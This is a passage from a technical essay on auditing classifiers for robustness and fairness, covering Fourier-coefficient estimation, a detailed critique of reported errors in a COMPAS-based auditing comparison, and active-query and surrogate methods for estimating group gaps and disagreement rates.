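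*Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) describes a practical alternative. The researchers ran the search on neural networks that encode messages, without knowing how large the coefficients would be. They varied the threshold together with the number of queries, which ranged from 10 to 800, and repeated each query setting ten times. They then re-estimated the weights of the surviving sets. If a new estimate fell below the threshold, they took this as a sign that the threshold was too low for the number of queries. An auditor could copy this check, but it only catches sets that the search should have discarded, not sets that the search missed.

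### Where Fourier estimates can beat random pairs

The method needs few queries when only a few coefficients are large. Suppose an auditor already knows that only four sets matter, as in the three-feature majority vote. With 1,000 random queries at δ = 0.25, the Fourier estimate of the disagreement rate has a standard error of about 0.005, compared with 0.020 for the uniform perturbation estimator, which would need about 16 times as many queries to match it. The number of queries still grows as 1/ε² for both methods, but the Fourier estimate has a much smaller variance because it avoids the randomness of individual perturbed copies.

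For some classifiers, an auditor can eliminate the estimation error. If a classifier is a decision tree that checks at most three yes-or-no features before each decision, every coefficient is a multiple of ¼, so an estimate that is off by less than 1/8 rounds to the exact value. With 20 features, there are 1,351 sets of up to three features, and about 1,400 random queries are enough to get all their coefficients right with 95% probability. The auditor then knows the exact disagreement rate at every flip probability. This requires no search or related pairs, because the same random queries can be used to estimate all the coefficients. But the auditor must know that the tree is this shallow, which an auditor with purely black-box access can't assume.

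The Fourier approach also works better under heavy noise, which damps the coefficients of large sets. At δ = 0.4, ρ is 0.2, and all sets of three or more features together contribute at most 0.2³ = 0.008 to the stability, or 0.004 to the disagreement rate. An auditor can therefore estimate the coefficients of the smaller sets and ignore the rest.

With few features and enough noise, the auditor doesn't even need a list. Summed over every set of features, the terms in the estimator combine into a simple product:

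Σ ρ^|S| χ_S(x)χ_S(x′) = (1 + ρx₁x′₁) × … × (1 + ρxₙx′ₙ).

The auditor can therefore query a batch of unrelated random inputs, form every pair and multiply the two labels in each pair. Each pair's weight is the product of a factor of 1 + ρ for every feature on which the inputs agree and 1 − ρ for every feature on which they differ. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the noise stability and needs no threshold or truncation. This is another use of importance sampling, in which the weights correct for drawing unrelated pairs instead of similar ones.

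For the three-feature vote in a file with 20 features, 1,000 queries used this way give a standard error of about 0.008 at δ = 0.25, compared with 0.020 for 500 random pairs. At δ = 0.05, the estimate is useless because its standard error is 0.27, compared with 0.012 for random pairs. The error is so large because two unrelated inputs are almost never as similar as an original and a lightly perturbed copy, so a few pairs with enormous weights dominate the average.

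All of these gains assume balanced, independent features. On skewed data, the formula itself can give the wrong rate for flips.

### Are real models sparse?

Whether an auditor can rely on a short list depends on how real models spread their weight. A low disagreement rate gives some information about this because, as Bun's notes explain, sets of at least 1/δ features together hold at most about 2.3 times the disagreement rate at δ. For example, if a classifier's disagreement rate is 5% at δ = 0.1, sets of ten or more features together hold at most 12% of its weight.

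Small sets can still be very numerous, with about two trillion sets of up to nine features when there are 100 features. The majority vote of 101 features has most of its weight on single features, yet no short list of sets describes it. The search requires a sparse classifier, one with most of its weight on few sets, and low disagreement doesn't guarantee sparsity.

Some evidence points to sparsity in neural networks. *SPEX* (2025) masks some of the words in a language model's input and treats the output as a function of which words are hidden. A six-word sentence has 64 possible patterns. In its experiments, and in earlier work it cites, most coefficients of these functions were close to zero and the large ones belonged to small sets. It applies the same approach to whole documents and to patches of an image. *ProxySPEX* (2025) looks for the same sparse interactions with fewer runs of the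 model. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) uses the Goldreich–Levin search to study representations inside neural networks, and notes that estimating only the large coefficients is enough if the weight is concentrated enough on them.

These methods aim to explain a model's output, but an auditor could adapt them to measure robustness. Code a visible word as +1 and a hidden one as −1, and suppose the model returns a label, also coded as +1 or −1. If each word of a text disappears with probability δ, the average label is Σ ρ^|S| ĥ(S), without squares, because every copy starts from the same fully visible text. The disagreement rate for that text is

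½(1 − h(x) Σ ρ^|S| ĥ(S)),

where h(x) is the label of the complete text. One list of coefficients would again give the rate at every δ.

The estimate could be badly wrong when δ is small. The coefficients are averages over all patterns, and almost all patterns hide about half the words. In a text of 100 words, a copy at δ = 0.05 hides five on average, while a random pattern almost never hides ten or fewer. A short list of coefficients could therefore reproduce the model's labels on nearly all patterns and still fail on the lightly edited texts that matter for robustness. Before relying on the estimate, the auditor should query the model on some of those texts, which again requires perturbed copies.

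## The COMPAS audit: measured errors of the two methods

Ajarra and colleagues compared the Fourier auditor with uniform perturbation on real records, and the auditor had the lower error every time. Their main test uses COMPAS data, the records of criminal defendants behind a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into a risk score of that name. The classifier is a logistic regression, a points system fitted to those records, so the test isn't an audit of the COMPAS software itself. Each method had 1,000 samples, and Ajarra and colleagues report these average errors over ten runs:

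| ρ | Uniform, robustness | Uniform, individual fairness | Fourier, robustness | Fourier, individual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.309 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| 0.35 | 0.299 | 0.248 | 0.139 | 0.092 |

In the table, the auditor's advantage rises and then falls as ρ increases. It goes from 0.017 to 0.255 to 0.160 for robustness, and from 0.007 to 0.262 to 0.156 for individual fairness. The paper states instead that the advantage increases with ρ. It also attributes the advantage to the auditor's faster theoretical rate, but the proof of that rate is faulty.

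### Which way the radius runs

Using these figures as evidence about the perturbation radius requires knowing whether a larger ρ means more noise or less. In the robustness formula, a larger ρ means less noise, and the three rows correspond to flip probabilities δ of 0.375, 0.35 and 0.325. The definition of individual fairness reverses the sign of ρ, so there δ rises from 0.625 to 0.675. If 11 features may change and ρ is 0.30, a copy differs from its original in 3.9 features on average under the robustness formula and in 7.2 under the fairness definition. The 2023 slides use the robustness formula's sign for both properties, which suggests that the fairness definition contains a sign error, but the experiments could have used either sign.

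In the same paper's general definitions, ρ is also the standard deviation of Gaussian noise and the greatest distance at which two people count as similar. In both cases, a larger ρ means a larger radius.

The uniform estimator's error doesn't grow steadily with the radius on any of these readings. If a larger ρ means less noise, its robustness errors from the smallest radius to the largest are 0.299, 0.333 and 0.033. If a larger ρ means more noise, the order is reversed. The Fourier auditor's errors rise with ρ throughout, so if a larger ρ means less noise, they shrink as the noise grows, as truncation error should. But truncation can't account for all of the 0.123 rise in its robustness error between ρ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.35, because with a fixed list of coefficients, the omitted ones can add at most 0.10 over that range.

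The three settings are also very close together. On the first reading, copies of a 20-feature record differ from the original in 7.5, 7 or 6.5 features on average. For the three-feature majority vote, the disagreement rate falls from 0.404 to 0.363, and the standard error with 500 pairs from 0.0219 to 0.0215. In theory, the sampling error should barely change across the table, but the reported error changes tenfold between the first two rows. The experiment includes no small radii, where disagreements are rare and relative error is the main concern.

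### Too large for sampling noise

The uniform estimator's standard error is at most 0.016 with 1,000 pairs, or 0.022 if "1,000 samples" means 1,000 queries, which make 500 pairs. An error of 0.333 is 21 standard errors in the first case and 15 in the second. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a single run of 500 pairs misses the true rate by 0.333 or more is below 1 in 10⁴⁷, and 0.333 is an average over ten runs. One would expect a typical error of that size from samples of only two or three pairs.

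Even the smallest error, 0.033, is a little larger than sampling error alone would explain. When the standard error is 0.022, the average distance between the estimate and the true value is at most 0.018, and the average of ten such distances would rarely exceed 0.027.

With 500 pairs, a uniform estimator measuring the right quantity should have had an average error of at most 0.018, and only one of the auditor's six errors is lower than that. If the right quantity was the noise stability, the bound doubles to 0.036, which is still below four of the six. The auditor therefore beat a baseline whose errors were far larger than they should have been, and the table gives no reason to prefer the auditor to correctly matched random pairs.

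### More features allowed to change

The longer version of the paper has a second test of radius, which varies l, the number of features that may change, at ρ = 0.30. For individual fairness on the same data and with the same kind of model, Ajarra and colleagues report these errors for uniform perturbation:

| Features that may change, l | Uniform estimator's error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.230 |
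| 7 | 0.244 |
| 10 | 0.254 |
| 11 | 0.267 |

Here the error does rise steadily. If the runs were independent, an average over ten of them, with 500 pairs each, has a standard error of up to 0.007, so each single step in the table could be chance. The total rise of 0.045 is less likely to be chance, because it is more than four standard errors of the difference.

The reported errors also rise by a fifth from l = 3 to l = 11, which is roughly the proportional increase expected from sampling error. For example, if a classifier takes a majority vote of 11 features, and the auditor picks l of them at random and flips each with probability 0.35, the disagreement rate is 0.18 at l = 3 and 0.40 at l = 11. With 500 pairs, the standard error then rises from 0.017 to 0.022, about a quarter. But the reported errors are about 12 times too large at both radii, so most of the error at l = 11 came from something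 already present at l = 3, and the results don't confirm that sampling error grows with the radius.

The results of this test also conflict with those of the first. At ρ = 0.30, the first table gives an individual fairness error of 0.309 for uniform perturbation, which is higher than the error at any of the five values of l. The longer version has a further table, covering other models and a dataset of students' school performance, in which uniform perturbation has an error of 0.050 for logistic regression on COMPAS. That table omits both ρ and l, so it can't show how error depends on the radius. A different setting may well explain the low figure, since 0.050 is close to the 0.036 reported at ρ = 0.25. Still, the error of the same estimator on the same dataset ranges from 0.036 to 0.309, and the published settings don't explain the difference.

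### Causes that could produce errors of this size

Measuring a method's error requires a true value to compare its estimate with. Ajarra and colleagues say only that they computed this value from the entire dataset, and they cite *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) for the procedure. Yan and Zhang ran logistic regressions on the COMPAS and student data, but they measured something simpler, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, which takes one label per record and no random changes. A disagreement rate also requires a choice of how to perturb each record. The choice of mechanism and formula could matter a great deal, but the number of perturbed copies would hardly matter, because one copy of each of 6,000 records already gives a standard error below 0.007.

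One possible cause is the paper's confusion of the disagreement rate with the noise stability. The estimator in its appendix counts disagreements, so if s is the stability, the estimator reports ½(1 − s). If the "true value" was s, the error would be

|½(1 − s) − s| = |½ − 1.5s|,

however many pairs the estimator used. For a large majority vote, s is 0.194 at ρ = 0.30, so this mistake alone would produce an error of 0.21. The Fourier auditor would be exempt, because it reports s as well. That fits the general pattern of large errors for one method and smaller ones for the other.

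The coding of the labels could also affect the measured errors. The paper introduces binary labels as 0 and 1, but its Fourier expansion requires −1 and +1. With 0 and 1, the average of h(x)h(y) is the share of pairs in which the classifier approves both records. For the same majority vote at ρ = 0.30, that share is 0.30 and the disagreement rate is 0.40, a gap of 0.10.

Skewed features are another possible explanation, because coefficients fitted to the dataset give the rate for redrawing features, while the estimator flips them. For repayment history, which is clean for 90% of applicants, the two rates differ by 0.22 at ρ = 0.30. For this cause alone to produce an error of 0.333 in a one-feature rule, the feature would need to have the same value in almost 99% of records. Combined with the confusion between disagreement and stability, the 90% feature can produce an error of 0.40.

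The two calculations may also have used different records. Ajarra and colleagues mention 1,000 samples from the COMPAS dataset, but also say that the uniform method samples "from the space of input features". If the uniform method drew every combination of features equally often, while the true value came from real records, the error could be even larger. In the earlier example of software with eight requirements, each of which 90% of real applicants meet, flips at ρ = 0.30 change the decision for 42% of real applicants. Among records drawn uniformly from all combinations, only one in 256 meets every requirement, and flips change fewer than 1% of decisions.

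The table sets these predictions beside the reported robustness errors. It uses the first reading of ρ and ignores sampling noise.

| Possible cause | Example classifier | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.30 | ρ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement compared with stability | Large majority vote | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| The same, with labels coded 0 and 1 | Large majority vote | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Flips compared with redraws | One feature, 90% clean | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
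| Flips compared with redraws | Eight requirements | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Flips compared with stability under redraws | One feature, 90% clean | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Uniform records compared with real ones | Eight requirements | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| **Reported error, uniform perturbation** | Logistic regression | 0.033 | 0.333 | 0.299 |

Several of these causes produce errors of the right size at ρ = 0.30 and 0.35, but none of the examples resembles the pattern in the last row.

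The results of the test with varying l are also hard to reconcile with the first cause. With l = 0 every copy equals its original, so the disagreement rate is 0, the stability is 1 and the error would be 1. As l grows, the disagreement rate and the stability approach each other, meet at one third, and then separate. For the majority vote of 11 features, the predicted error is 0.45 at l = 3, 0.09 at l = 7 and 0.20 at l = 11, but the reported error keeps rising as l grows.

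### The jump between ρ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.30

Readers can check the reported errors without knowing how the researchers computed the true value, because the errors bound the gap between the two methods' estimates. At ρ = 0.25, the robustness errors are 0.033 and 0.016, so the estimates differ on average by at most the sum of the errors, 0.049. At ρ = 0.30, the errors are 0.333 and 0.078, so the estimates differ by at least the difference between them, 0.255. Increasing ρ by 0.05 therefore widened the gap by more than 0.2. The individual fairness errors imply almost the same widening, from at most 0.065 to at least 0.262.

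That is more than the two methods' results should change. The auditor's search for large coefficients doesn't depend on ρ. If the search returns the same list of coefficients, raising ρ from 0.25 to 0.30 increases each factor ρ^|S| by at most 0.05. The squared coefficients sum to at most 1, so the result also changes by at most 0.05.

The disagreement rate moves even less if the features are balanced and independent, by at most 0.025. Skewed or dependent features allow a larger change, but there is still a limit. With 20 binary features, one could generate the copies for δ = 0.375 and δ = 0.35 in such a way that more than 90% of them were identical. The disagreement rate can then change by no more than 0.093, for any classifier and any population. Adding the auditor's 0.05 gives a total of about 0.14, well short of 0.2. (If ρ were itself the flip probability, the total would be about 0.25,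 but to get near it almost every record would have to be equally close to the decision boundary.)

So something other than ρ probably differed between those two rows. The researchers may have used a different model, data encoding or reference value, or one of the entries may be a mistake. The limit depends on the number of features, which the comparison doesn't state. The jump would be possible only if the data had at least nearly 60 binary columns. A one-hot encoding of criminal charges could have that many, but the limit is a worst case, and a logistic regression on a varied set of real defendants should stay far below it.

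### A check that involves no perturbation

Ajarra and colleagues also tested both methods on statistical parity, the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. This test needs no copies, so it can help to separate faults in the perturbation from faults elsewhere. It covers three datasets, the third a survey of drug use, and three kinds of model. In each cell, the uniform method's error comes first and the Fourier auditor's second:

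| Data | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.077 and 0.006 | 0.225 and 0.147 | 0.077 and 0.006 |
| Student performance | 0.132 and 0.030 | 0.225 and 0.147 | 0.077 and 0.006 |
| Drug use | 0.254 and 0.220 | 0.116 and 0.040 | 0.127 and 0.120 |

The uniform method's errors are again too large to be due to chance. Chance alone should produce an average error of at most 0.025 with 1,000 labels divided equally between two groups, and at most 0.056 with only 200 labels. All nine errors exceed 0.056. The cause can't be confusing disagreement with stability, or flips with redraws, because comparing two groups' approval rates involves neither distinction.

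A difference in the records could have caused the errors. Suppose 90% of one group and 60% of the other have a clean record, and a model approves everyone with a clean record and no one else. The true gap in approval rates is 30 percentage points. If the auditor draws every combination of features equally often, a clean record is equally common in both groups, and the estimated gap is zero however large the sample. This is the most likely of the causes considered here because it is the only one that could explain the errors in both kinds of test, but it does not explain the jump between ρ = 0.25 and 0.30.

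In the statistical parity results, the neural network has the same pair of errors on the COMPAS data as on the student data. The random forest's pair is also the same on both datasets, and it matches the logistic regression's pair on COMPAS. Two averages of ten random runs could agree to three decimals by chance, but this many matches suggest that someone copied entries from one part of the table to another.

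A third method in the same test, based on an active learning procedure from Yan and Zhang, had an error of 0.312 for logistic regression on COMPAS, about four times that of uniform sampling. In their own experiments on these two datasets, Yan and Zhang found that at least one active method generally estimated parity more accurately than random sampling. They used at most 120 labels and measured error differently, averaging it over all models consistent with the labels, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, but the difference is another reason to doubt the reference values.

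### What would settle it

Neither version of the paper resolves these questions or identifies which cause is responsible. Ajarra and colleagues posted the longer version in October 2024 and had not revised it by February 2026. The AAAI version gives the same errors for the three values of ρ and the same two conflicting definitions, but omits the test with varying l. In September 2026, two of the three researchers published *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*. Its experiments concern gaps between groups, so it provides no second measurement of robustness or individual fairness.

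The AAAI version links to the researchers' code, and anyone who runs it could separate the causes with a few short tests:

1. Set the flip probability to zero, so that every copy equals its original. The disagreement rate must be 0. If the reference value is 1, it is the noise stability.
2. Compare the share of each feature value among the copies with its share among the originals. Redraws preserve these shares, while flips push them towards one half.
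3. Compare the approval rate among the sampled originals with the rate in the full dataset. A large difference means that the two calculations used different records.
4. Print the estimates and the reference value for each ρ instead of only the distance between them. If the reference jumps between 0.25 and 0.30, the fault lies there.

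## Choosing real records to query

If an auditor's queries don't resemble the population, the estimate can be wrong even with many queries. This may have happened in the COMPAS comparison. Sending only records from a representative dataset avoids this problem and rules out impossible applicants. The auditor can compare people in the dataset who already resemble each other, or pick the records whose labels reveal most about the classifier.

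### Comparing neighbours in the data

In *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), Zemel and colleagues measured individual fairness by comparing each person with their nearest neighbours in the data. They called the result consistency. The auditor queries the classifier on all N records, finds the k records nearest to each one, and calculates

consistency = 1 − (1/N) Σ |h(xᵢ) − h̄ᵢ|.

Here the labels are 0 and 1, and h̄ᵢ is the average label of the k nearest neighbours of xᵢ. If the software approves an applicant but only three of their five nearest neighbours, that applicant adds |1 − 0.6| = 0.4 to the sum. That 0.4 is the share of neighbours with a different label, so 1 minus the consistency is the disagreement rate when the perturbation replaces a record with one of its k nearest neighbours, picked at random.

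The measure needs few queries, since 6,000 of them with five neighbours each give 30,000 comparisons (though not independent ones). But the auditor can't choose the perturbation radius freely, because it depends on how many similar people the dataset contains. In a dataset of 6,000 records with 20 balanced, independent binary features, for example, only about one record in nine has another that differs from it in at most one feature. For almost nine in ten, the fifth-nearest neighbour differs in three.

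An auditor interested in single changes could use just the pairs that differ in one feature, but the dataset contains only about 340. At a true rate of 5%, the standard error is then about 1.2 percentage points, and the auditor can't reduce it without finding more people. For the average record to have one neighbour within one feature, the dataset would need about 50,000 records, or 27 billion if there were 40 features.

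Real people cluster, so the radius also varies from person to person. In a sparse region, different labels may reflect a real difference between two people. Consistency averages close and distant comparisons, so it doesn't give the disagreement rate at any one radius. At large radii, a dataset also can't show how the classifier treats values outside the recorded range.

The result also changes with the size of the dataset. Suppose the software approves everyone above an income threshold, and the auditor compares each of 6,000 evenly spaced applicants with the two nearest on each side. Only the four applicants closest to the threshold have a neighbour with a different decision, and 6 of the 24,000 comparisons show a difference. With 600 applicants, it would be 6 of 2,400, so the measured inconsistency would be ten times as high for the same software.

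High consistency can hide discrimination. If the software refuses everyone from a district where almost all residents are Black, an applicant's nearest neighbours probably live in the same district and are refused too. Leaving race and district out of the distance would reveal the difference in treatment, but the auditor has to know which fields to leave out. The auditor can rarely compare people who differ only in race, because the 6,000 records contain only about 17 such pairs.

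### Querying where candidate models disagree

Yan and Zhang choose records for what their labels reveal about the whole model. Their auditor knows what type of model the software uses, such as a linear classifier, and has a large supply of unlabelled records. One of their methods works as follows:

1. Start with every model of the known type as a candidate.
2. Take a batch of records, twice as large as the one before.
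3. Query only the records on which at least two remaining candidates give different labels.
4. Remove every candidate that gets one of these labels wrong.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds fixed in advance, then pick any remaining candidate and calculate the gap between two groups' approval rates from it.

Step 3 saves queries because the real model is one of the candidates. If all the candidate models approve an applicant, so does the software. Suppose the software approves everyone above an unknown income threshold, and the auditor sorts 6,000 applicants by income. The auditor can work out all 6,000 decisions, and therefore the exact gap, from 13 queries by always querying the applicant in the middle of the undecided range. With 1,000 random queries divided equally between two groups, the standard error of the estimated gap could be as high as 3.2 percentage points.

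For linear classifiers with d features, Yan and Zhang cite results in which the number of queries grows as d ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε², provided the population is well behaved. With 20 features and ε = 0.01, that is 92 compared with 10,000, ignoring constants. (Their own method for linear classifiers and normally distributed features has a similar cost, but it queries invented points to find where the boundary crosses each axis.)

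So few queries are enough only if the real model is among the candidates. Suppose the software also refuses 60 applicants from one village whose incomes are above the threshold. The 13 queries would probably miss all of them, and the answers wouldn't reveal the mistake. If all 60 belong to a minority of 600 people, the estimated gap is off by 10 percentage points. The list of candidates is also hard to handle in practice. Ajarra and colleagues could run the method only for logistic regression on COMPAS, the only case where they had a finite list.

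### Reconstruction error and the minority's share

The candidate the auditor finally picks is a surrogate, an approximate copy of the software. A surrogate that gives the same label as the software for almost everyone can still get the gap between groups badly wrong. Let α be the share of the population that the surrogate labels differently from the software, and p the smaller group's share of the population.

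Within each group, the surrogate's approval rate is off by at most the share of members who get a different label. That share is the group's contribution to α divided by the group's size, which is at least p. Adding the two groups gives

error in the gap ≤ α/p.

With α = 2% and p = 10%, the gap could be off by 20 percentage points if every error is in the smaller group and in the same direction. If the errors are equally common in both groups, the gap is off by at most 4 points. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 point with a 10% minority requires a surrogate that is wrong about at most one person in 1,000. Yan and Zhang therefore set α to pε, while Ajarra and colleagues use the same bound to argue against reconstruction.

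### Random or active queries for flexible models

If the auditor knows nothing about the type of model, every way of labelling the records remains possible, and one label gives no information about any other. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, compare query strategies in this setting. They measure the spread, which is the difference between the largest and smallest gap among all models that agree with the answers so far. They prove that

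spread = 2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 2 queried).

The software might approve all of a group's unqueried members or none of them, so the group's approval rate can vary by the share of members not queried. If the auditor queries 10% of each group, the spread is 1.8 out of a possible 2, whichever records the auditor picks. So no active strategy can leave a smaller spread than randomly sampling the same number of records from each group.

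The spread can be much larger than the estimation error. With 6,000 records in two equal groups, querying a random 10% of each group gives 600 labels and estimates the gap with a standard error of at most 0.041. The spread is still 1.8 because it also covers models that behave completely differently on the unqueried records.

Godinot and colleagues draw the same conclusion for models that can fit any training labels and still be accurate elsewhere. Their proof is weaker here because it gives only a lower limit on the spread, which is zero or negative when the auditor queries the same share of both groups. A simulation supports the conclusion better. Its models memorized labels for some of 1,000 records and gave all the others the same label. When they could memorize more than 70% of the records and the auditor queried 100, choosing those 100 at random left the same spread as choosing them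 optimally.

Yan and Zhang prove a related lower bound on the number of queries needed for an estimation error of ε. Let d be the VC dimension, the largest number of records that models of the given type can label in every possible way. If d is at least 1,600 and ε is at most 1/40, every method needs on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) queries for some population and some model. Random sampling is therefore close to optimal in the worst case once d exceeds 1/ε².

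An auditor can still reduce the error by choosing how many records to take from each group. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues) compares sampling in proportion to the population, sampling groups equally, and an ideal split that requires knowing each group's variance. With 1,000 queries and a 10% minority, the standard error is up to 5.3 percentage points with proportional sampling and up to 3.2 with equal sampling.

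Knowing the variances often helps little. If the approval rates are 50% and 90%, the ideal split reduces the standard error only from 2.6 to 2.5 points. Similarly, de Vos and colleagues concluded that basic sampling methods are often effective.

### Comparing groups without learning the model

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* proposes using active queries without reconstructing the model. The auditor submits a set of real records, one from each group, and learns only how the decisions differ. With two groups, this difference is +1, 0 or −1. The auditor keeps a list of candidate comparison functions, called bias probes, and queries only where they disagree. With k groups, each comparison takes k ordinary queries.

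The paper estimates that reconstruction takes about d/ε² queries and that sampling each group directly takes about k/ε², apart from a factor of log(1/η). The reconstruction estimate is pessimistic, since Yan and Zhang cite d ln(1/ε) queries for linear classifiers.

For bias probes, ε is the share of comparisons that the learned probe gets wrong. The number of queries needed depends on the star number s and on v, a counterpart of the VC dimension for more than two labels. The star number is the size of the largest set of comparisons in which each comparison is the only one where some candidate disagrees with a fixed reference candidate. The paper proves that the number of queries is at least on the order of the larger of v and min(s, 1/ε). It is at most on the order of v/ε, or about s ln(1/ε) if s is small.

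With s = 20, v = 10, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the upper bound is about 190 comparisons, up to a constant factor, while 2/ε² is 20,000. This is consistent with the 1/ε² limit for arbitrary classifiers, because the smaller bound requires the auditor to start with a restricted list that includes the right probe.

In the experiments, bias probes generally had much smaller errors than both alternatives after 1,000 queries. Reconstruction had almost no error when it found the right model in a finite list. On COMPAS with a linear model, the average error was 0.00002 for bias probes and 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's method. A single wrong decision among about 6,000 records would shift the gap by at least 0.00016, so both methods' estimates were essentially exact.

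The small datasets make the other results hard to interpret. The German credit data has 1,000 records, and the student data has 395 in the version Godinot and colleagues used. With 1,000 ordinary queries, an auditor could label every record in either dataset and know the gap exactly.

### Auditing when the model will change

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, consider an owner who plans to replace the software. The auditor receives a random sample of records with the current software's labels, along with a list of possible replacements, and looks for one with the same gap between groups. For a finite list F, the number of labelled records needed is on the order of

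(18/ε²) ln(8|F|/η).

With 1,000 possible replacements and ε = η = 0.05, the formula gives about 86,000 records. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 7,000 labels are enough to estimate the current gap to the same accuracy. The formula gives a larger number because it uses the same sample to estimate the gaps of all the replacements too. An auditor with plenty of unlabelled records could run the replacements on those without querying the current software, so the number of labels needn't grow with the number of replacements.

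For infinite lists, Ajarra and Basu replace the VC dimension with a measure that counts only differences in how a model treats the two groups. For straight-line boundaries in two dimensions, this measure is about 2.3, while the VC dimension is 3. The number of queries needed still grows at least as fast as 1/ε².

With 1,000 samples, their error was 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on the student data, whether the replacement was a neural network or a random forest. The COMPAS figure is close to what chance alone would produce in a random sample of that size. The text says the error stayed below 0.005, which matches neither figure.

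### From group fairness to robustness

Both papers extend their methods to robustness, but neither extension gives the disagreement rate. Ajarra and Basu define robust risk as the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change leads to a wrong label. This worst-case measure can be far higher than the disagreement rate, and it requires the true label. For one record with 20 binary features, confirming that changing up to three features never leads to a wrong label can take 1,351 queries, most of them on invented records.

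The work on bias probes treats robustness as a gap between the original inputs and a "ghost group" of perturbed copies. This gap can be zero even when many decisions change. For example, a majority vote on three balanced features approves half of the originals and half of the copies at every δ, but 29.7% of decisions change at δ = 0.25. The gap misses these changes because it doesn't depend on how the auditor pairs copies with originals. Measuring the disagreement rate requires comparing each copy with its own original.

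An auditor could instead estimate the disagreement rate from a surrogate g, by perturbing records and running g on them without any further queries. Let e₀ be the share of real inputs on which g and the software h give different labels, and eᵣ the same share for perturbed copies. If g is right about both an input and its copy, it is also right about whether their labels differ. The same is true if g is wrong about both, because there are only two labels. The surrogate therefore misjudges a pair only if it is wrong about exactly one of the two inputs, which gives

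|D(g) − D(h)| ≤ Pr[g is wrong about exactly one] ≤ e₀ + eᵣ.

Training on real records controls only e₀. If the perturbation keeps the population's distribution, as conditional redraws do when they are modelled correctly, eᵣ equals e₀ and the bound is 2e₀ at every radius. Other perturbations produce records unlike the training data, so eᵣ can grow with the radius.

For example, suppose 90% of applicants have a clean repayment history, and a second field, "no missed payments", always has the same value in real records. The software uses only the first field, but the surrogate approves people only if both fields are favourable. The two models agree on every real record, so e₀ is zero and the surrogate gives the exact gap between any two groups. No number of queries on real records can tell the models apart. With independent flips, however, they have different disagreement rates:

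| Flip probability δ | Software's rate | Surrogate's rate | Surrogate's error on copies, eᵣ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.088 | 0.048 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.188 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.250 |

The error in the disagreement rate grows from 0.038 to 0.200. If ten fields always agreed and the surrogate required all ten, the error at δ = 0.25 would be 0.60.

An auditor who still has a list of candidates can detect this problem by calculating each one's disagreement rate. If the rates range from 0.25 to 0.40, querying real records hasn't been enough to determine the real model's rate. A narrow range is reassuring only if the real model is on the list.

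The auditor can make better use of the surrogate by calculating D(g) from as many simulated copies as necessary, then querying the software on a smaller random sample of perturbed pairs. For each pair, the auditor scores the software 1 if its two labels differ and 0 if they agree, then subtracts the surrogate's score for the same pair. Adding the average difference to D(g) gives an estimate of D(h) that the surrogate's mistakes don't bias.

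The variance of one difference is at most the share of pairs that the surrogate misjudges. If that share is 5% and the true rate is 0.25, the variance is at most 0.05, compared with 0.1875 for the uniform perturbation estimator. The auditor then needs about a quarter as many pairs for the same standard error.
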